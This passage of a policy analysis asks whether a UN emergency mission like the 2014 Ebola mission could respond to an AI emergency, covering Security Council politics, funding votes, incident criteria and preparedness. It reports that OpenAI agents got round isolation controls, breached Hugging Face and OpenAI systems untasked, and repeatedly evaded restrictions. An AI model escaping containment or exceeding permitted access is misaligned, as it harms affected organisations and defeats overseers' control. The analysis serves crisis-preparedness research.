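The legal route that Ban used in 2014, which avoids the veto, is still open for an AI emergency mission. But in 2014 three governments had asked for help, the Security Council agreed that the outbreak threatened peace, no great power objected, and the Assembly approved the initial funding by consensus. For AI, all four of these political conditions were missing or in doubt in early December 2026. No government appears to have proposed an AI mission, so any estimate of its chances must be inferred from 2014 and from what states have said about AI in general.

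### A request from the affected states

The presidents' appeal of August 2014 gave Ban the consent of the three countries where people were dying, which were also where his staff had to work. In an AI emergency, the UN might also need to work in countries that had not been harmed. Suppose an AI system developed in one country shut down hospitals in ten others. The ten governments could invite a UN team to help restore services, and the UN would need nobody else's permission to work there. But the engineers who understood the system, the logs of what it had done and perhaps the computers running it would be in the developer's country, and the UN could not reach them unless that country's government also agreed.

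In the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Liberia, one of the three countries that appealed for help in 2014, now has a seat on the Security Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Council in September that it could not wait for a total collapse before organizing collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also warned against regulating AI too heavily.

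These governments want a say in how the world manages AI, which falls well short of asking for a UN mission. Australia had a more direct reason to seek help. On 23 September its prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. He does not appear to have asked the UN for help, and Australia has its own experts. The states most likely to ask would be those with few specialists, as in 2014, and most of them do not host a leading AI company.

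### France's case for the Security Council

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, though it had debated AI before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent".

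France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain. Knowledge of computer security, biology or chemistry can serve peaceful or harmful ends, and the Council already deals with weapons of mass destruction. Linking a new problem to the Council's existing work was a cautious approach, and the US ambassador had done the same in 2014 by raising Ebola through the Council's work on peacekeeping in Liberia. France's argument fits an attack carried out with AI better than a system that escapes its developers' control, although the meeting covered both.

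The law would probably not prevent the Security Council from acting on an AI emergency. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that the Charter defines threats by their effects, whatever technology causes them. It also describes the Council's decisions about what threatens the peace as political rather than strictly legal, and cites the Ebola resolution as an example of how broadly the Council has interpreted such threats. The Council used weaker wording for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security.

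Political agreement is much harder to find. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and the Council's responsibility for peace. France was the only permanent member to join. According to the Stimson Center, the statement's careful wording reflected divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a dedicated Council body on AI, and that nobody has properly worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace. The September meeting does not appear to have produced a resolution.

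UNMEER did not legally need the Security Council's finding. An AI mission might need the Council more, because only the Council can impose a mission on a country that refuses it. The United States and China host most of the leading AI companies, and both can veto a resolution. A Secretary-General could therefore send a mission to countries that wanted help without risking a veto, but could not send one to a veto-holding country that refused it.

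### Would the great powers object?

No permanent member had anything to lose from a mission against Ebola, but the United States has repeatedly opposed UN authority over AI. In June 2026, a senior State Department official rejected a global governance framework for AI and urged partnerships among market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Donald Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in September (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). At the Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

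Kratsios was objecting to permanent international control. A temporary mission that helped hospitals recover from an attack would not have to set rules for American companies, so a US government could support it without changing its position. But a mission that asked to examine an American model would look much more like the oversight that Trump rejected.

China's position is friendlier to the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against powers using their lead in AI for "digital hegemony" and said that technology companies should submit to public regulation. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though that position is easier to hold while no UN team is asking to enter a Chinese company. China has been wary of the Council taking up related subjects. When the Council discussed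 ransomware attacks on hospitals in 2024, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums would suit it better.

The table lists each permanent member's position at the September meeting. The British and Russian positions come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The last column is inference, because nobody asked these governments about a mission.

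| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 | Likely attitude to an AI mission |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI is within the Council's remit, and states should write common rules through the UN | Supportive |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure safety, make companies transparent and guard against accidents | Open to it |
| China | AI should benefit everyone, and no power should use it to dominate others | Supportive in principle, less so inside China |
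| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and talks should be between governments and by consensus | Opposed to outside inspection |
| United States | Dialogue must not become global governance, and fast progress is no reason to pause | Opposed, unless the mission left American companies alone |

The United States and China have nevertheless reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents", which it treats as separate from the UN's work. The deal could make a UN mission easier to create, because two governments that exchange information about an incident may agree sooner on what happened, but it could also make a mission seem unnecessary to them. If an incident began in one of the two countries, their officials might prefer to deal with it privately, and the countries that suffered the damage would be left out.

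### Who would establish the facts?

In September 2014 Ban could cite a count of cases and deaths and an emergency that the WHO had formally declared six weeks earlier. AI has no equivalent of the WHO's declaration, and countries do not even share a definition of an AI incident. Bengio asked the Council in September for a shared definition and a common system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast and accurate reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to notify one another of incidents that affect global security.

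Without such a system, states could argue for weeks about whether an emergency existed and who had caused it. Russia has already raised this objection about cyberattacks, telling the Council in 2024 that their sources were "extremely difficult to identify" and that debates could turn into unproven accusations. Diplomats didn't face this problem with Ebola because nobody had to identify a culprit before sending doctors.

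The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess evidence for all governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where every country can discuss policy, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. Both bodies are meant to inform governments and help them agree, but neither can inspect a data centre, send a response team or order a company to shut down a model.

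The panel could still help a Secretary-General make the case for a mission. In September it published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can examine a particular incident as well as general trends. But that account came about two months after the event, and waiting that long for agreed facts would be disastrous in an emergency that grew as fast as Ebola did in 2014. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, the panel itself warned that the evidence policymakers needed might arrive too late for them to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

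In November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he said countries should use comparable evaluations and common terminology, and learn from serious incidents (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework needed "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

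This plan is mainly meant to prevent disasters. It would help an emergency mission if it gave governments a shared way to recognize a serious incident, much as doctors in different countries use the same definition of an Ebola case. But it would not supply staff or money. The year Guterres asked for is also short, given that member states refused in 2024 to endorse even his Emergency Platform.

Guterres will also be unable to finish the work, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. At the start of that month, the Council had not recommended a successor. Liberia's ambassador, who presides over the Council in December, promised to consult every member about the choice (allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General* (2026)). Ban's decision as Secretary-General started UNMEER, so a permanent member that opposed an AI mission might prevent one by vetoing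 a candidate who seemed likely to create it.

### Counting votes for a budget

Like UNMEER's, an AI mission's budget would need a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. A vote on 25 November 2026 gives a rough idea of how divided its members are about the UN's role in AI. The Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Leaving out the abstentions, the share in favour was:

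79 ÷ (79 + 57) = 58 per cent

That was enough for the committee, but with 57 votes against, a budget would have needed 114 in favour. To reach that number, 35 of the 47 abstaining states would have had to vote yes.

However, the vote did not test support for an AI mission, because the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development, and its support for the panel and the dialogue. Russia had introduced the draft, which may have lost it some votes. Many opponents objected more to how the text came about than to the UN working on AI. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Several of these states would probably support emergency help for a country in trouble, and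 France had argued for a larger UN role two months earlier.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, but it could not stop the Assembly by itself. At the same meeting, the committee approved a text on trade by 134 votes to three, with the United States among the three. If an AI mission had support that broad, the Assembly could vote for its budget despite American opposition.

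Collecting the money would be harder. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member, and has slashed its funding for the organization, according to *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (Slodkowski, 2026). The Assembly initially authorized $49.9 million for UNMEER. The American share of a mission that size would be about $11 million, which other members could cover if they wanted to. The larger difficulty is that an American refusal to pay would come on top of existing cuts, which leave the Secretariat with less money to advance and fewer people to lend.

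Donors financed most of the 2014 response outside UNMEER's budget, but they have been less generous in the 2026 Ebola epidemic, although they know the disease well. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. If the UN struggles to pay for delegates to attend a meeting, it would have trouble financing a large response to an AI emergency unless rich countries were frightened enough to fund it.

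### Would a shock create agreement?

Fear might change governments' positions considerably. In the summer of 2014, the West African governments went from resisting alarm to asking for UN leadership, and Russia and the United States then cooperated despite their conflict over Crimea. Governments' statements about AI in 2026, made before any disaster on that scale, may therefore be a poor guide to what they would accept during one.

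Altman made a similar argument to the Security Council, saying that rival countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology" and should do so again, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The US–China arrangement gives his argument some support. The two governments reached it after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and while American officials were publicly rejecting global governance. This shows that the US could oppose UN oversight and still cooperate on emergencies, though the timing does not prove that the incidents led to the arrangement.

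UN officials who doubt that states will agree on AI are mostly talking about treaties. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach. UNMEER, by contrast, needed a modest budget and permission to enter a few countries, and governments could support it without a treaty or new obligations.

An AI mission might not get the same result, because the countries it needed to enter might refuse to let it in. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had little to lose by admitting UN staff. A government that hosts a leading AI company would expose trade secrets, and possibly military ones, to an organization that includes its rivals. That government would also have better experts than the UN could send. Even during a disaster, it could plausibly say that its own agencies and the company were dealing with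 the problem, and that outsiders would slow them down.

A disaster can also divide governments. COVID-19 was a much greater shock than Ebola, yet a dispute between the United States and China delayed the Council's response. An AI disaster could begin with a worse dispute, since other governments would want to know whose system had caused the damage and who should pay for it. The government of the country that produced the system would have a motive to dispute the evidence. The incidents of summer 2026 did not soften the American position on global governance, but they did far less harm than an epidemic.

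The companies have been more welcoming. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI alone. If the law allowed it, a company could give a UN team logs and technical advice, which might be enough to help other countries repair their systems. But the company could not admit UN officials if the national government objected.

A mission that helps countries recover from damage could follow the 2014 sequence closely, perhaps again within a few days of an appeal, so the argument about shock is stronger there. The argument about refusal is stronger for a mission that has to investigate or stop the system causing the damage. If that system were American or Chinese, that country's government could keep the mission out even if every other UN member supported it. In late 2026 the American government seemed more likely to refuse than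 the Chinese government.

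## Which parts of the Ebola mission would carry over to an AI emergency

Even if the Secretary-General announced an AI mission, the Assembly funded it and the affected governments admitted its staff, the mission would still need people, equipment and something useful to do with them. Ban could assemble UNMEER quickly because most of its parts already existed in 2014. The WHO had a response plan, the Secretariat had aircraft, and doctors knew how to stop Ebola. An AI mission would begin with much less. None of the recent research on AI crises appears to use UNMEER as a model, so the counterparts in this table are inferences.

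| Part of the 2014 response | AI counterpart | In place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO's emergency declaration | Agreed criteria for an international AI emergency, and someone to apply them | No, only proposals and differing national rules |
| The WHO as medical lead | An agency that can diagnose failures and advise governments | No |
| Rosters of specialists | Engineers and security experts whose employers have agreed to lend them | Apparently not at the UN |
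| Aircraft, vehicles and treatment beds | Backup systems, and the staff and cash to run services by hand | Partly, through relief agencies |
| Ebola Crisis Managers | A senior official in each affected country | No, but the UN could appoint them quickly |
| An end to the grave threat from Ebola | Services restored and the faulty system under control | No agreed test |

### An alarm with agreed criteria

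WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared the Ebola emergency late, but governments at least knew that the decision was hers. For AI, they have only separate national and regional rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) covers several of them. A European code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. China lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan, and its guidelines for AI services define four levels of severity. None of these rules seems to require anyone to warn a foreign government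 whose hospitals use the affected AI system.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Some events would trigger one immediately, even if nobody was hurt: a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights (the files that contain the trained system), or a developer losing control of a system. Other incidents would qualify only if they reached the top two of five severity levels and needed several countries to contain them. Near misses could lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support.

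The criteria were applied to ten real and constructed incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for an alert, and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state's use of AI for espionage, but gradual harms were harder to catch. In one case, an AI system produced about 6,700 non-consensual fake images an hour at its peak. No single image was severe enough to qualify, so the case qualified only when the images were assessed together.

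Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. California's law, for example, treats the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The WHO's rules are stricter for some diseases, requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

Criteria for declaring an emergency would help an AI mission start sooner, but the WHO already had criteria in 2014. Its officials delayed because they feared offending governments and harming trade. Someone deciding whether to declare an AI emergency would face similar pressure from the country whose company made the system, and better criteria would not remove it.

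### No WHO to lead or to overlap with

The UN body with the most technical knowledge is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel writes about non-military AI without prescribing policy, and its secretariat includes staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The panel could help a mission interpret evidence but could not run the response.

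Other UN bodies work on AI too. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a group with Chinese and British co-leads that favours a UN-centred system, lists a UNESCO ethics recommendation, the telecommunications agency's regular summit and UNICEF guidance on children. This work helps governments write policy, but is little use to one whose hospital records have just become unreadable.

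An AI mission would have very few specialist organizations to coordinate, so it would avoid one of UNMEER's main faults, duplicating work that the WHO and OCHA did better. But a small mission would also struggle to do what UNMEER did best, which was to get other organizations to fill gaps.

An AI emergency mission would also have no standard response to apply. Ebola responders knew what to do but struggled with the scale of the work. An AI failure might come from a faulty update, a deliberate attack or a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and each would need a different response. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offered a starting point but might not be enough as AI agents became more capable.

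The people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it. A mission could borrow them, but the company would probably need them during the same crisis. They would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be investigating their own employer, which might have to pay for the damage. Independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, avoid that conflict, but it would take time to agree on what they could see and publish.

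### Who can stop a system

UNMEER's most useful assets were its borrowed aircraft and vehicles. In some AI emergencies, being able to switch a system off would help most, but the UN cannot do that.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models during research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

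Nothing in the Ebola response worked nearly as fast, but the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. Someone must first notice the problem and decide that stopping the job is justified. The figure also applies to research jobs, not to every product OpenAI's customers use. No company can switch off a copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded and runs on their own computers, and switching off a model does not repair the systems it has damaged.

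Stopping a widely used system can also cause harm. If clinics rely on a model to order medicines, shutting it down would stop the correct orders along with the mistaken ones. A UN mission could not require a shutdown, but it could help the company decide by collecting evidence from the affected countries. It could also warn the clinics beforehand and help them switch to another method.

Ebola responders could find patients and their contacts in the districts where people were falling ill. In an AI emergency, staff in the affected districts could record the damage and keep services going, but they could not trace its cause from there if the computers and engineers involved were abroad.

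### What a mission could have added in July 2026

The breach of Hugging Face is the best recent test of these limits. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some safeguards to measure the full risk. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, the models got round controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They were working as AI agents, which can carry out many steps without a person directing each one.

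Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. The attack took place between 9 and 13 July, according to dates released by Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

The table compares the West African epidemic with the breach, counting days from the first known Ebola death on 28 December 2013 and from the start of the attack on 9 July 2026.

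| Stage | Ebola | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone confirms the cause | Day 83 | Day 12 |
| First official public announcement | Day 84 | Day 7 |
| The spread or attack ends | After about two years | Day 4 |
| UN response | Day 265, the Assembly endorses UNMEER | Day 74, the scientific panel publishes an assessment |

A UN mission could not have helped contain the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in four days. UNMEER took six to eight weeks to reach full capacity after the General Assembly endorsed it. Even a UN team already on call would have needed Hugging Face's permission to enter its systems, and the company contained the attack without such a team.

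The UN might have done more to shorten the eight days between the end of the attack and OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had been able to send a confidential description of the attack to every large AI company, one of them might have recognized its own agents sooner. That would have required a list of contacts and an agreement that companies would check their records when asked. Both can be arranged without a mission, but they have to be in place before an attack.

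A body created afterwards could have looked for other victims. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* found that OpenAI's agents had got round restrictions at various times since May, and that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In mid-September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company had disclosed six more cases and was introducing an internal process for reporting them. A week later, Australia's prime minister revealed the intrusion into his government's health statistics. A UN team could have asked other governments to search for similar activity and helped those that lacked the experts to do so.

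In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the UN panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a flaw in the models and neglected companies' legal liability. If they are right, regulators and courts had more to contribute in July than any international team of engineers. The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, because the panel also said the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But it would affect a mission's design, since investigating a company requires legal powers that UNMEER never had.

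### A slow failure of public services

An emergency that developed over months would give the UN more time. In one hypothetical case, five poorer countries use the same AI service, run by a foreign company, to order medicines for public clinics and approve welfare payments. The company updates the model, and the new version makes more mistakes with records in local languages, so some orders disappear and some families stop receiving money. The service keeps running, so each health ministry blames its own clerks or suppliers, and patients with diabetes or HIV begin to miss treatment.

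This resembles the early months of the Ebola outbreak, when Guinea's first investigators missed the cause and the virus spread undetected in Sierra Leone. It is also the kind of harm that Gomez and colleagues found hardest to detect. One lost order is minor, and nobody can say whether the clinic would have received its medicines without the AI. An official would have to connect thousands of errors in several countries before the harm looked severe.

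Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they compare losses with the usual level and act when they exceed a set limit. A health ministry could track the share of orders that fail to arrive and sound an alarm when it rises abnormally. The five ministries would have to count failed orders the same way, which would be difficult where records are poor. But they could sound the alarm without first proving that AI was to blame, and alarms in several countries at once would suggest a common cause.

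If the five governments and the UN moved only as fast as in 2014, the cause would become known after about 12 weeks, and the governments would ask the UN for help 23 weeks later. A mission would then need 9 to 11 weeks to reach full strength, more than ten months after the first failures. About half of the delay would fall between the diagnosis and the request for help, and only a fifth to a quarter between the request and full deployment. A shared alarm could therefore save more time than a faster mission, if governments acted on the alarm.

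The role of country-level manager is the part of UNMEER that would carry over most easily, because the managers' influence did not depend on medical knowledge. In each country, a manager could bring together the health and finance ministries, donors and the AI company's representatives, and tell the government which clinics to supply first. The managers would need technical advisers but would not have to be engineers.

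A head of mission could also negotiate with the company for all five governments. Each might be a small customer with little influence over when the company restored the old version or shared its records, but together they would have more. UNMEER's regional design had a similar advantage when it moved laboratories and vehicles between countries, although the Ebola crisis involved no equivalent company to negotiate with.

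Much of the remaining work would be ordinary relief. Clerks would have to process orders on paper, trucks would have to reach clinics that had run out of medicines, and families would need cash. The WHO, UNICEF, the World Food Programme and UNDP have experience of such tasks, so several agencies could lead on the consequences of the AI emergency even though no UN agency could lead on the AI itself. A large new mission might get in their way, as UNMEER did. A senior coordinator inside the existing relief system, like the one the UN sent to Bunia in 2026, would probably suit this emergency better. They would need a small technical team and direct access to the Secretary-General.

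If AI agents disabled the same ministries' ordering and payment systems in a weekend, the companies and national cybersecurity teams would have to contain the attack with whatever they already had. The UN could still help afterwards, because rebuilding databases and checking who had missed payments could take months, and by then the incident would look much like the slow one.

### When an AI mission could leave

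Ban could judge when to close UNMEER largely by the number of new patients, but no comparable count would show that an AI system was safe. The UN panel warned that ending the July activity did not show that people would keep control of more capable agents, so a mission that waited for the general danger to pass might never close.

Gomez and colleagues offer a better starting point, although they devised their four tests to judge whether damage is irreversible. The tests are whether responders have contained the incident, whether people have regained control of the system, whether its technical condition is back to normal and whether society has recovered. A mission could withdraw in stages as each test is met. In the slow scenario, engineers might leave once the company had corrected the model and clinics had received their usual orders for three months. The country-level managers could stay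 until families had received the payments they were owed.

The handover would be harder than in 2015, when the WHO was ready to take over. Relief agencies and national ministries could take on the work on medicines and payments, but no UN body could keep monitoring the AI system. That job would fall to the five governments, which had missed the original problem, or to the company that caused it.

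### What needs to exist beforehand

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) looks for government capabilities that would be useful in many different AI crises. It covers four types of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each, it collects scenarios that differ as much as possible, rather than the most likely ones. It defines a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed system, and assesses whether a government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much difference it would make.

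Mengesha and colleagues judged that, in most cases, a government could not use a capability in time without preparing it in advance. Existing institutions did better in the biological and cyber scenarios than in those where people lost control of an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated to be indispensable, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The evidence is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one. They say they treat the rankings as tentative.

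Their comparison of coordination with containment is still useful for judging a UN mission. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tested. But when they counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome without serious side effects, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32 per cent. A UN mission would be better placed to coordinate than to contain, because companies and their host governments have most of the means of containment. The UN could therefore help in nearly every crisis but would rarely decide the outcome.

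The same study gives a reason not to copy UNMEER too closely. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic as its greatest risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. If the UN based its plan for an AI emergency on Ebola, it could make a similar mistake by assuming that victims are easy to find or that the cause stays in one region.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies do little to fill the gap. These policies specify when a company must add safeguards or withhold a model, but seldom explain how it would work with governments, cloud providers or hospitals if prevention failed. Mengesha compared them with arrangements for nuclear accidents, pandemics and critical infrastructure. In all three fields, organizations agree beforehand to notify one another, use compatible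 procedures and meet in a standing forum. Mengesha relied on comparison and earlier research, and did not run a new test of how AI companies behave in a crisis.

The study by Zhang and colleagues also focuses mainly on prevention. It recommends that Chinese regulators require companies to test for dangerous capabilities and set safety measures in advance. They write that they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. That priority is reasonable because prevention spares people the damage. But a UN mission would be a fire escape, so it would also have to be in place before an emergency.

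Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, an AI company might state who could halt a model at night and how long it would keep its records, and a health ministry might explain how clinics would manage without the model. Companies may resist because a written plan limits their freedom and could reveal weaknesses. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to government contracts and taking money from companies that fail to act as promised.

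These studies and the two scenarios suggest a fairly clear division between work that can wait until an emergency begins and work that must be done beforehand. The UN could appoint a coordinator and country-level managers after the emergency began, because it would not know earlier which countries needed them. It could also wait until then to raise money, negotiate with the company and help restore services. Definitions, alarms, contacts at companies, rights to see records, staff-loan agreements and backup methods have to be ready in advance. UNMEER managed without several of these because the Ebola outbreak continued for months after the mission arrived.

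Some of this preparation has started outside the UN. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China reached a deal on AI incidents that provides for a communication channel and a further dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The announcement gave few details. Poorer states are outside that deal, but they could protect themselves in part by writing terms into contracts before they buy an AI service. They could require the company to answer emergency calls, keep records and restore an earlier version on request. They could also have clinics practise ordering medicines on paper once a year.
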